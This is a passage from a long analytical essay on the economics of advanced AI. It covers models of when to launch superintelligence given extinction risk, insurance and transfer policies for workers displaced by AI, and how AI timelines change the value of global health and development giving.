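where δ is the discount rate. The first term is smaller than before because AI adds only eight percentage points of growth. The second term is there because extinction would now destroy a future in which people keep getting richer. At a discount rate of 4%, w is 7.5 at the stopping point, which takes 15 years to reach. At 1%, it is 6, the present value, so society should never switch the AI on.

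Houlden also asks whether a six-month pause is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI growth of 30% a year. Houlden finds that the pause helps only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The pause raises the discounted value of the future by at most 3.27%, and typical losses are around 0.4%.

These results probably understate the case for pausing. A recalculation with θ = 2, a discount rate of 2% and the larger fall in risk gives a gain of about 0.2%, where Houlden reports a loss. In August 2025, Houlden also corrected a related calculation in which society chooses the length of the pause. The original code had missed some of the best solutions, and in the corrected results a pause is optimal in more cases.

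The results of this extension depend on how much safer a pause would make AI. Houlden warns that stopping work on AI is unlikely to make it safer unless people invest in safety research in the meantime.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives longer life as the main reason to hurry towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares developing it to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, which in this case is mostly ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to find treatments that restore youth.

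People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the cut-off would be 33%. It would also differ greatly by age. With the same 20 extra years, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, but someone with 60 years left should accept only 25%.

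Both conditions compare launching now with never launching. In practice, a policymaker can wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r. In Bostrom's timing model, the best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (0.07%). Before that point, a year of safety work saves more expected life than a year of ordinary deaths costs. The formula gives the following delays.

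| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 5 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little while people keep dying, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Adding a 3% discount rate makes the policymaker wait somewhat longer, because centuries of extra life count for less. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rises from nine years to eleven.

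However, safety may not improve at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until the most advanced ones exist. They can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects safety to improve very fast for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then more slowly. In many of these cases, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach the capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

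This plan works only if somebody can make the pause happen. A leading developer could pause until its competitors catch up, but Bostrom thinks any such lead is only a few months. A government ban could drive the work to less careful countries or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a ban, so that AI advances faster when it ends. A government that helped companies hurry and then failed to make them pause would have given up years of safety research for nothing. Partly for reasons like these, Bostrom does not present the analysis as a policy recommendation.

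Another weak point is the assumption that only superintelligence can greatly extend life, since ordinary medicine or more limited AI might do it too. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence. Fewer people would then die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence than during a ten-year wait at today's death rates, and a delay that long could be right.

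### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom's calculations deliberately include only people now alive. Delay harms them because some will die of ordinary causes before superintelligence arrives, but humanity can continue after everyone now alive has died. Delay threatens future generations because humanity could go extinct in the meantime from another cause, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, that superintelligence might have prevented.

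A 2021 model by Damon Binder, which Bostrom summarises, weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. If success would end the background risk and nothing matters except humanity's survival, the best moment to launch is when the remaining AI risk has fallen to

p = h/(h + r)

where h is the background extinction risk per year. This is Bostrom's rule with extinction in place of individual death. Suppose that the AI risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. A policymaker who counts only people now alive should launch when it reaches 19%, after nine years. One who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the background risk at 0.1% a year, should wait until it reaches 0.9%. That takes 38 years, by which time about 60% of the people now alive would have died.

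Future generations are a reason to wait longer, but neither rule supports a permanent ban. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more years. If superintelligence could keep humanity safe for millions of years, even a very dangerous launch would be better than never launching it.

The 38-year wait also depends on four decades of steady safety progress. If progress stopped for good after ten years, the AI risk would stay at about 17%. Further waiting would add background risk without reducing the AI risk, so even a policymaker who cared only about humanity's survival should launch then. A policymaker who thought progress would resume should keep waiting.

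Future generations also matter less if life stays dangerous after superintelligence arrives, because humanity would then gain only a little time by surviving one catastrophe. Harris, in a summary of *High Risk, Low Reward*, credits this argument to the philosopher David Thorstad. If the danger does persist, the interests of people now alive are a larger share of what is at stake.

### Growth as a way through a dangerous period

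Binder assumes that background risk stays the same until superintelligence arrives. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let it depend on technology and on spending on safety. They argue that a general slowdown in technological progress usually makes humanity less likely to survive.

Their argument begins with what they call state risk, the danger of living with technologies that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. The total risk from any stage of technology is its yearly risk multiplied by the years spent there, so moving through it twice as fast halves the total. Speed helps even if the next stage is more dangerous, because humanity would have to pass through that stage anyway. Stopping keeps the same yearly risk in place forever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

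Speed improves the odds of survival only if technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that growing wealth could make it safe. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk first rises with new technology and then falls as safety spending catches up. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after a similar one proposed for pollution. The risk falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving for good only if θ is above 1. High curvature therefore supports caution in Jones's model, where growth brings only consumption, but supports growth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, where it also pays for safety.

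In an example that starts in 1949, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of risk.

But much of the danger from AI may be what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, which comes from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. The effect of faster development then depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is proportional to speed raised to the power k, the total risk of making a given amount of technological progress is proportional to speed raised to the power k − 1. At k = 1, speed makes no difference, because going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years. At k = 2, going twice as fast doubles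 the total risk. AI development could be like this if rushing leaves less time to learn from each system before building the next.

A simple calculation can combine the two kinds of risk. Suppose that existing technologies pose a risk of 0.1% a year, and that AI development poses 1% a year at today's speed, with k = 2. If s is the new speed as a multiple of today's, the risk of making one year's progress at today's pace is

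0.1%/s + 1% × s

This is lowest at s = 0.32, so the safest speed is about a third of today's. If AI development posed a risk of only 0.1% a year, today's speed would be the safest, and at 0.01% the safest speed would be about three times today's. The argument for speeding up therefore depends on how the danger of building AI compares with the danger humanity already faces. The abstract of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), is consistent with this. It says the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

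Rivalry between countries could stop greater wealth from leading to greater safety. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called Carl argues that countries will build dangerous technology for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner also mention that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their results assume good policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse them.

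They also show that faster growth can be fatal when safety measures improve with time rather than with technology. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks as years pass. Humanity may survive indefinitely if growth is slow, but a catastrophe is certain if growth is fast enough. If AI safety depends on treaties, new institutions or long experiments, it may resemble this example more than the ones in which faster growth helps.

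Another commenter on the early draft noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the next 100 years, although it lowered the risk in the long run. If humanity's fate depends on what happens with AI in the next few decades, safety spending by much richer descendants will come too late.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The discussion so far has assumed that the policymaker knows the size of the risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a government that does not yet know whether a new technology is harmful. Each sector of the economy can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back.

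The government learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is harmful. Suppose the government starts by putting the probability of harm at 50%, and that if the technology is harmful, the harm would become apparent at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability falls to 27%, and after twenty to 12%. The best plan is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the technology early and the others follow as confidence grows. Private firms will move too fast if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes set for each sector or, if that is impractical, a ban on using the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

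Faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. In this model, a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and the damage is permanent in sectors that cannot switch back. With a discount rate of 5%, permanent damage that grows by 2% a year has a present value of 1/(0.05 − 0.02) = 33 times the first year's damage. If it grows by 4%, the multiple is 100. A year's delay gives up only that year's benefits. Over time, faster progress also makes the new technology more attractive compared with the old one, so the result holds only after a certain date.

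This result depends on the assumption that benefits and damage grow together. It would not hold if the harms stayed the same size as AI improved. The calculation also works only when growth is below the discount rate. That excludes the 10% or 30% growth that Jones and Houlden consider, unless the government discounts the future extremely heavily.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that governments may discover some harms only when people use the technology, so waiting would teach them nothing about those harms. Suppose that in each of two periods, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, also causes damage of 3. Full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. A government that could not learn from this should adopt AI if the chance of harm is below one in three. A government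 that can learn and withdraw the AI after a bad result should try it if the chance is below one in two, because the damage would last only one period, while a harmless technology would bring benefits in both. A sign error in the condition in Gans's January 2024 draft would raise this cut-off to 100%.

Caution makes sense again if the government cannot withdraw AI after adopting it. In the same example, if the chance of harm is one in three and wider use makes the harm more likely to show up, the best choice is to adopt AI in half the economy at first. If adoption were reversible, the best choice would be to adopt AI everywhere.

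Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which a society can observe and respond to. Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so evidence about that risk has to come from tests, weaker systems and near misses, all of which are available before full deployment.

The value of waiting for such evidence depends on whether it could change the policymaker's decision. Suppose that a system is equally likely to carry no risk or a 60% risk of extinction, and that a year of testing would reveal which. If success would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, launching at once, with an average risk of 30%, gives 0.7 × 60 = 42 expected years of life. Testing first, and launching only a safe system, gives about 50. If success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, launching would be better than never launching even at a 60%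 risk. The test could not change that decision, and waiting a year for it would reduce life expectancy by about 23 years, unless researchers used the time to make the system safer.

In Bostrom's model, testing helps because repeated passes lead to an early launch and repeated failures lead to more safety work. The tests can identify a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, so a system that passes may still be too dangerous to launch by the standards of anyone who cares mainly about future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that the tests are also useless if the people in charge would launch even after a failure.

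## The view that society should insure people against losing their work

In a jobless boom, many workers would lose their income while owners of capital grew richer, whereas extinction would affect everyone. Nobody yet knows whether such a boom will happen or exactly whose jobs would go. People usually insure against large, uncertain losses like this, as they do against house fires.

Suppose a government assigns a 15% probability to a scenario where a worker's income falls from $60,000 to $20,000. Under log utility (θ = 1), a dollar is worth three times as much to the worker after the fall. Let one unit be the value of a dollar to the worker at $60,000. A dollar paid in every scenario is then worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.3 units. For the same expected cost, the government could insure the worker by paying $6.67 only if the fall happens, which is worth 0.15 × 6.67 × 3 = 3 units. The advantage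 shrinks as the payment grows. Once the payment has brought the worker's income back up to $40,000, another dollar is worth only 1.5 units.

Insurance that replaced the worker's whole loss would cost $6,000 on average (15% of $40,000), and under log utility the worker would pay up to about $9,100 for it. But an ordinary insurer could not safely sell it, because displacement could hit most customers at once. Fire insurance works because few houses burn down in the same year. An insurer that collected $6,000 each from ten million workers would have $60 billion and might suddenly owe $400 billion. Only those who become richer in the same scenario, mainly the owners of AI companies, could reliably pay.

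### AI shares as insurance

Workers could try to insure themselves by buying shares in AI companies. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how well this would work. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and most of an appendix, and AI agents generated the rest, including the model and proofs, from his specification.

In the model, a household receives part of the economy's total consumption and AI owners receive the rest. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In the main case, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. It also raises dividends from listed AI companies 3.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for other companies. AI shares therefore pay most when the household most needs money, so investors will pay extra for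 them. If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. The gap is smaller if a singularity might cause extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the dividends.

The protection is partial because much of the gain goes to assets that households cannot buy, such as founders' stakes and shares in companies that are not yet listed or do not yet exist. Dynan and colleagues quote an estimate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

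Cost is another obstacle. On the model's figures, the worker in the example would need to own AI shares that already paid about $18,000 a year before the rise in dividends could replace the lost $40,000. Those shares would cost about $480,000, or eight years' pay, and the worker would have to keep all of that money in one industry.

The AI-written text also argues that people without insurance may want to block AI even when it will probably benefit them. In its example, a very cautious household permanently gives up 1% of its consumption to stop a technology that has a 70% chance of increasing its share if a singularity comes. Chen warns in the preface that the proposition behind this example is wrong as written and holds only when there is no extinction risk. The example includes that risk. Even without the proposition, uninsured workers have more reason to oppose a technology that might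 ruin them.

### When transfers are worth their cost

If households cannot buy enough insurance, a government could tax AI owners after a singularity and give the money to everyone else. In Chen's model, the household's consumption afterwards, as a multiple of its earlier level and leaving out ordinary growth, is

(1 + η) × [φ + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα)/α]

Here η is the jump in total consumption, α is the household's original share, and φ is the fraction of that share it keeps. The government taxes owners at a rate τ and loses a fraction δτ of the revenue to waste, fraud and administration, so the fraction lost rises with the tax rate. The household is fully protected when the whole expression is at least 1.

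In a very large singularity, total consumption rises tenfold but the household keeps only 5% of its former share, so its consumption halves without help. With a 30% tax, it would consume 3.5 times as much as before, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue. The AI-written text concludes that explosive growth can make even very inefficient transfers worthwhile.

But a tax can protect the household even without explosive growth. With α at 0.7 and the same rule for waste, a tax of about 4% is enough in the large singularity. In the main case, where the economy grows by only half, the tax must be about 23%, which is not impossible.

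This calculation leaves out the harm to the people who pay. Under log utility, a small transfer does more good than harm if the fraction that reaches the recipient is greater than the recipient's income divided by the taxpayer's. To help someone on $20,000 by taxing someone on $60,000, more than a third of the money must reach them. If the taxpayer has $600,000, anything over one-thirtieth is enough. The model also assumes that the tax does not affect economic growth. Dynan and colleagues warn that higher taxes on capital would reduce saving and investment, and that capital can move abroad.

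### Choosing policies for several scenarios

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, recommends preparing for three cases at once: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five. When he wrote, he gave each a probability above 10%. He advises governments to test their tax and welfare systems against all three and to start programmes that can grow, such as a small basic income. Paying everyone $500 a year would cost the United States about $165 billion, or half a per cent of GDP. The payments would be poorly targeted at first, but the government could later raise them without building a new system.

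Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas by how fast and severe the change might be. For nearly any scenario, it lists training grants, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes and faster permits for AI infrastructure. For moderate disruption, it adds help for displaced workers and taxes on computing power or on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. For the fastest scenarios, it reserves public investment funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes and other new sources of revenue.

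The trouble with this order is that some policies for the fastest scenarios take the longest to work. Anthropic (2026) partly corrects for this in a later framework by recommending investment accounts for every American while unemployment is still around 5%, because the accounts need years to grow before people depend on them.

The table applies some of the main policies to the worker who earns $60,000. It assumes that unemployment benefits replace half of the old wage, with no upper limit, and that wage insurance pays half the difference between the old and new wages for two years. The last row assumes that half of OpenAI, at the company value implied by Ransohoff's estimate, is divided equally among Americans and pays out 4% a year. It also assumes that the shares rise tenfold in value if AI displaces workers.

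| Policy | Worker keeps the job | Worker finds a job at $20,000 | Worker finds no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits for 26 weeks | Nothing | Up to $15,000 before the new job starts | $15,000 in total |
| Unemployment benefits for 52 weeks | Nothing | Up to $30,000 before the new job starts | $30,000 in total |
| Wage insurance | Nothing | $20,000 a year for two years | Nothing |
| Basic income | $15,000 a year | $15,000 a year | $15,000 a year |
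| Equal stake in half of OpenAI | About $50 a year | About $510 a year | About $510 a year |

Wage insurance is useful if AI pushes people into worse jobs, but not if there are no jobs. Until 2022, the United States offered it to older workers through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs because of imports. Studies cited by Dynan and colleagues found that it raised employment and earnings in the short run. Anthropic cites American evidence that the scheme paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue, but says studies from Canada and Germany are less encouraging.

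Retraining has the same limitation, because it can help only if employers want the new skills, and its record is mixed even in normal times. The best results come from short programmes that screen applicants and train them for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. One study of Trade Adjustment Assistance found that training and other support raised earnings for several years, but the gain had faded after a decade, perhaps because technology had changed the demand for skills again. Many of the bills before Congress would still pay for training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. One would give employers a tax credit of up to $2,500 per worker each year.

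Any scheme limited to people displaced by AI would have to establish why each person lost their job. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which had to establish that imports were the cause, failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Proving that AI was the cause would probably be harder. Unemployment insurance avoids this problem because it pays whatever the reason for the layoff, but it excludes many self-employed and informal workers.

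### Payments that start automatically

Several proposals from 2026 link help to the unemployment rate. A bill from Senator Ron Wyden would allow unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks when the rate reaches 8.5% (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A draft from Senator Brian Schatz would start a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters in a row (Kumaresan 2026, *AI Tax Coming?*). Anthropic's framework reserves larger income support for unemployment of about 10%, and at that level it would also support rules to slow displacement.

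All three triggers would operate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 11.9%. In the harshest case in Dynan and colleagues, AI raises unemployment by two percentage points over thirty years and reduces the share of adults in the labour force by four points. If unemployment started at 3.8%, it would end at 5.8%, so only Schatz's trigger would operate. Most of the displaced workers would have stopped looking for jobs, so official statistics would not count them as unemployed. A trigger based on the share of adults in work would detect this, although it would have to allow for an ageing population.

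Triggers can also be late, because in Korinek's scenarios wages collapse only when AGI is close. He suggests also watching AI's performance on work tasks, investment in AI and its adoption by businesses. Displacement could be very fast if it comes during a recession. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Ordinary benefits usually last 26 weeks, so the first workers to lose their jobs could run out of benefits just as a two-quarter trigger took effect. Payments might then take months to arrive, as they did in many states during the pandemic. The think tank Third Way proposes a trigger based on a sudden rise in layoffs, which would react sooner.

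A more sensitive trigger will cause more false alarms. Suppose one works in 80% of cases where displacement happens and fires by mistake in 10% of cases where it doesn't. With the numbers from the first example, the value per expected dollar is

(0.15 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.85 × 0.1 × 1) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 2.2

This is less than 3 but much better than the 1.3 from paying in every scenario. For unemployment benefits, 2.2 is probably too low, because benefits paid after a false alarm in an ordinary recession would still help people who have lost their jobs. However, the calculation does not show the harm to people whom the trigger misses, which may be a reason to provide some help before it fires.

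Longer benefits can also discourage people from looking for work. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues finds that unemployed people search harder when their benefits are about to end. This matters less when jobs are scarce, and Anthropic cites evidence that extensions during the 2008–09 recession and the pandemic had little effect on job searches. Extending benefits only in downturns therefore avoids much of the drop in job searching that permanently longer benefits would cause.

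Income is also only part of what people lose. In a survey of 12,000 Americans, 67% thought a world where most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Asked how people should get an income in such a world, 39% preferred guaranteed public jobs and 31% a universal payment. In August 2026, Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill to fund such jobs with a tax on large AI companies (*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The tax would start at 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raised more, and would increase with unemployment (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). At 3%, $100 billion of AI revenue would pay for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each.

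The bill would fund construction as well as care for children and older people. Dynan and colleagues think care is the better choice, because construction now needs more skilled workers and equipment than it did when the government created millions of jobs in the 1930s.

### Owning and taxing AI capital

A government can promise generous payments and then be unable to collect the money. Wages provide much of today's tax revenue, so if they fall, revenue falls just as more people need help. Dynan and colleagues estimate that in their harshest case, US federal debt after thirty years would be lower by 94% of GDP if the extra income went to both workers and owners in the richest fifth of households. If it all went to owners, debt would be lower by only 49% of GDP, because capital income is taxed at a lower rate.

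In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore expect the main tax burden to move away from labour. They want governments to distinguish between AI services sold to consumers and AI that businesses use to produce other things, because taxing the second kind discourages productive investment. Casar's bill has the opposite aim, since its supporters want to offset the tax advantage that companies now get from replacing workers with machines. Whether a tax on automation is wise depends partly on how large that advantage is.

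A tax on consumption could capture some AI wealth even if the government acted late, because owners would pay when they spent their gains. It would raise little from owners who kept reinvesting. Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* also considers a later stage in which AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources. It compares taxing those systems to harvesting a resource that grows. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future.

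Owners may be able to block such taxes later, so a government could buy part of the companies before the gains arrive. Dynan and colleagues point out that giving up a public stake would face larger political and legal obstacles than cutting a tax rate, which a narrow majority in Congress can do. Companies also have less reason to hide profits from their shareholders than from tax collectors. A public stake pays most when displacement makes owners rich, as a household's AI shares do in Chen's model. Unlike most households, a government could invest in private companies.

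However, public stakes would have to be enormous to replace wages. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give the public shares in them. Half of OpenAI is worth about $1,300 per American, which is why the last row of the table is so small. Even if the shares rose a hundredfold, they would pay each American only about $5,100 a year. Buying shares with borrowed money also exposes taxpayers to losses if AI is less profitable than expected. And a government strong enough to take half of these companies now might have less reason to worry about taxing them later.

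### If new jobs appear

Many economists expect AI to create new work, as earlier technologies did. Blake notes that AI had not caused widespread unemployment by late October 2026. Solon and Gramm argue that past efforts to ease workers into new jobs did little for those workers and raised costs for society, and that a larger safety net could leave millions idle. Their objection is stronger against permanent programmes than against payments that start only if jobs disappear, since those payments would cost little if few jobs disappear, as they expect.

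New jobs may not help the people who lost the old ones. Employment fully recovered in the American areas most exposed to the surge in Chinese imports in the 2000s, according to research cited by Dynan and colleagues. But almost all the recovery came from new people entering the local workforce, and very few of the workers who had lost their jobs found new ones there. Another study found that men who had lost long-held jobs still had higher death rates twenty years later. Wage insurance and well-designed training would therefore be useful even if AI eventually creates as many jobs as it destroys.

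Large permanent transfers are harder to justify on those grounds. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* argues for a new system because whole industries might disappear, leaving displaced workers with no similar work to move to. A government that thinks this unlikely could still pass a law now that starts payments only if employment falls. The main risk would be that a future government repeals the law before payments begin, under pressure from the people who would have to pay for them.

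## The view that help for people in need today should continue

Wage insurance and basic incomes would protect people who may lose their work to AI, but many other people already need help. About 847 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, a 2026 article from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A donor who helps these people can often see results within a year or two, and those results are good whatever effects AI has later.

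Researchers have measured many of the benefits of helping people in need today. GiveWell (2026), which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention and estimates that the money will save over 235,000 lives, or roughly one for every $4,300. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) cites a large randomised trial in which mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14%. CGD reports that programmes giving very poor families livestock, savings accounts and coaching usually raise their consumption by $1.30 to $4.30 for each dollar spent, and that the gains last at least a decade.

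Forecasts for grants that help people in need today can be badly wrong. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), a webinar about past grants, staff described a grant that had about twice the expected impact per dollar, and the researcher Alex Cohen called the estimates "pretty noisy". But GiveWell found the error by checking the results afterward, and nobody can do the same for an AI safety grant's effect on the risk of extinction.

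There is also plenty left to fund. In countries where the International Rescue Committee runs nutrition programmes, at least 20 million children a year suffer from severe wasting, the most dangerous form of malnutrition. The organisation can treat only 600,000 of them, but it estimates that it could reach 10 million a year within five years for $450 million annually. GiveWell's largest grant pays for 92 million bednets, about half of which GiveWell believed nobody else would have funded, according to *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*.

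### How a chance of transformation changes the ranking

Some programmes in this field do depend on a forecast of AI, because much of their benefit comes decades later. An estimate that counts a child's higher earnings in 2055 assumes that earnings will still matter then and that schooling will still affect them. A hazard rate can allow for the chance that they won't. If h is the chance each year that the world changes so much that a benefit stops mattering, a benefit of one unit a year for n years is worth

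(1 − (1 − h)^n)/h

With h at 10%, a benefit spread evenly over 40 years counts as only 9.85 years of benefit, about a quarter of its full value. A benefit that arrives entirely this year keeps all of its value. The table applies the formula to illustrative programmes, with h at 10% and at the 4.4% that Ord's forecast implies.

| Programme | When the benefit comes | Value kept at 4.4% a year | Value kept at 10% a year |
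|---|---|---|---|
| Food for a hungry child | This year | 100% | 100% |
| Bednets | Malaria prevented over 3 years | 96% | 90% |
| Cash | Half at once, half from investments over 10 years | 91% | 83% |
| Training for an adult | Higher income for 40 years | 47% | 25% |
| Schooling for a child | Higher income for 40 years, starting in 10 years | 30% | 9% |

At the 10% rate, schooling that looked twice as good as cash before the adjustment looks about a fifth as good as cash afterward. To stay ahead, it would have to start out nearly ten times as good as cash, or three times as good at the 4.4% rate. The adjustment hardly changes the value of bednets because they last only about three years. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* therefore thinks AI should not affect people's willingness to fund bednets unless they expect the upheaval within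 about four years.

CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* reports returns of more than 10 to 1 for building schools in middle-income countries. If those returns are mostly later earnings, the 10% rate would reduce them to roughly 1 to 1. The author, an education researcher, admits that skills may soon have little economic value, but argues that every child should have the chance to learn about the world and discover their talents. That may be a good reason to fund schools, but it doesn't help a donor compare a school with a vaccination campaign. School meals, which one Kenyan charity provides for $0.30 per child, are easier to defend because children benefit from them the same day.

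GiveWell already makes a small adjustment for upheaval. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) explains that GiveWell discounted future income by 4% a year. Of that, 1.7 percentage points were for rising incomes, 0.9 for benefits that compound over time, such as better nutrition, and 1.4 for the chance that a catastrophe, political instability or a change in the economy would prevent the gains. The post argues that 1.4 is too low. At the time, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 50%, equivalent to a constant 3.8% chance each year.

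Raising the total discount rate from 4% to 7% would reduce the estimated value of deworming by about 45%. Deworming charities treat children for parasitic worms, and most of the benefit GiveWell counts is higher income in adulthood. Joshi, in a review for the research group SoGive, recommended a smaller increase, to 4.8%, which would reduce the estimated value by about 15%. GiveWell has said that even a 10% rate probably would not change its list of top charities, which mainly prevent deaths.

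### Lives and incomes

Saving a child's life, like schooling, produces benefits for decades, but it should not get the same discount, because extra years of life still matter when the world gets richer. A commenter on the 2022 post suggests that only the risk of extinction or global catastrophe should reduce the value of saving a life. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. A child who would otherwise live another 60 years can then expect to live about 55. If the chance of killing everyone were 50%, the child could expect about 35.

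Charity evaluators have not settled how to handle this. Joshi found that GiveWell applied its allowance for catastrophe inconsistently between different kinds of benefit. The evaluators of a later report on GiveWell's discount rate disagreed about how to discount health benefits (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*).

AI could make saving a life worth more. If a child saved today has a 20% chance of living another 200 years instead of 60, the child can expect to live another 88 years on average, ignoring the risk of catastrophe. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, a 1% chance would add about 13 years to the original 60. These gains depend on medicine that does not exist and would have to reach poor countries. A less speculative reason to favour health is that richer people put a higher value on a year of life. Coey (2026) takes this point from a 2007 paper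 by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones and applies it to an economy with AGI.

The value of later income depends on whether poor countries share in a boom. Suppose a donor buys a family an asset that will pay it an extra dollar in the future. Under log utility, that dollar is worth a third as much if the family's income triples in a shared boom, and twice as much if the family is left out and its income halves. With the credences from the four-scenario illustration, the dollar keeps

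0.55 × 1 + 0.20 × ⅓ + 0.15 × 2 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.92

of its value. A hazard rate that treats every transformation as the end of the benefit is therefore too pessimistic about assets that keep paying.

Schooling is different because it raises income by a percentage, so under log utility a shared boom would not by itself make it less valuable. Schooling would lose its value if employers stopped needing human skills, which in a jobless boom could happen just when an extra dollar would help most. Livestock or savings would probably keep more of their value.

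Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) gives reasons to expect that many countries will miss out on economic growth from AI. AI could speed up the search for drugs against tropical diseases and the breeding of crops that survive heat and drought, but these improvements may not make countries rich. Mobile money in East Africa, for example, reduced poverty, but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. Manufacturing with cheap labour has been poor countries' most reliable route to growth, and automation in rich countries could remove that advantage. AI surveillance could also help bad governments stay in power without improving the economy. Rethink Priorities does not estimate how likely any of this is, and says formal models of the effects on trade are still needed.

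Even if the gains from an AI boom are widely shared, they might take years to reach the poorest countries. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year but affects a recipient only five years after it arrives, a 40-year benefit keeps 37% of its value, compared with 25% if AI affects the recipient immediately.

### Whether short timelines call for faster giving

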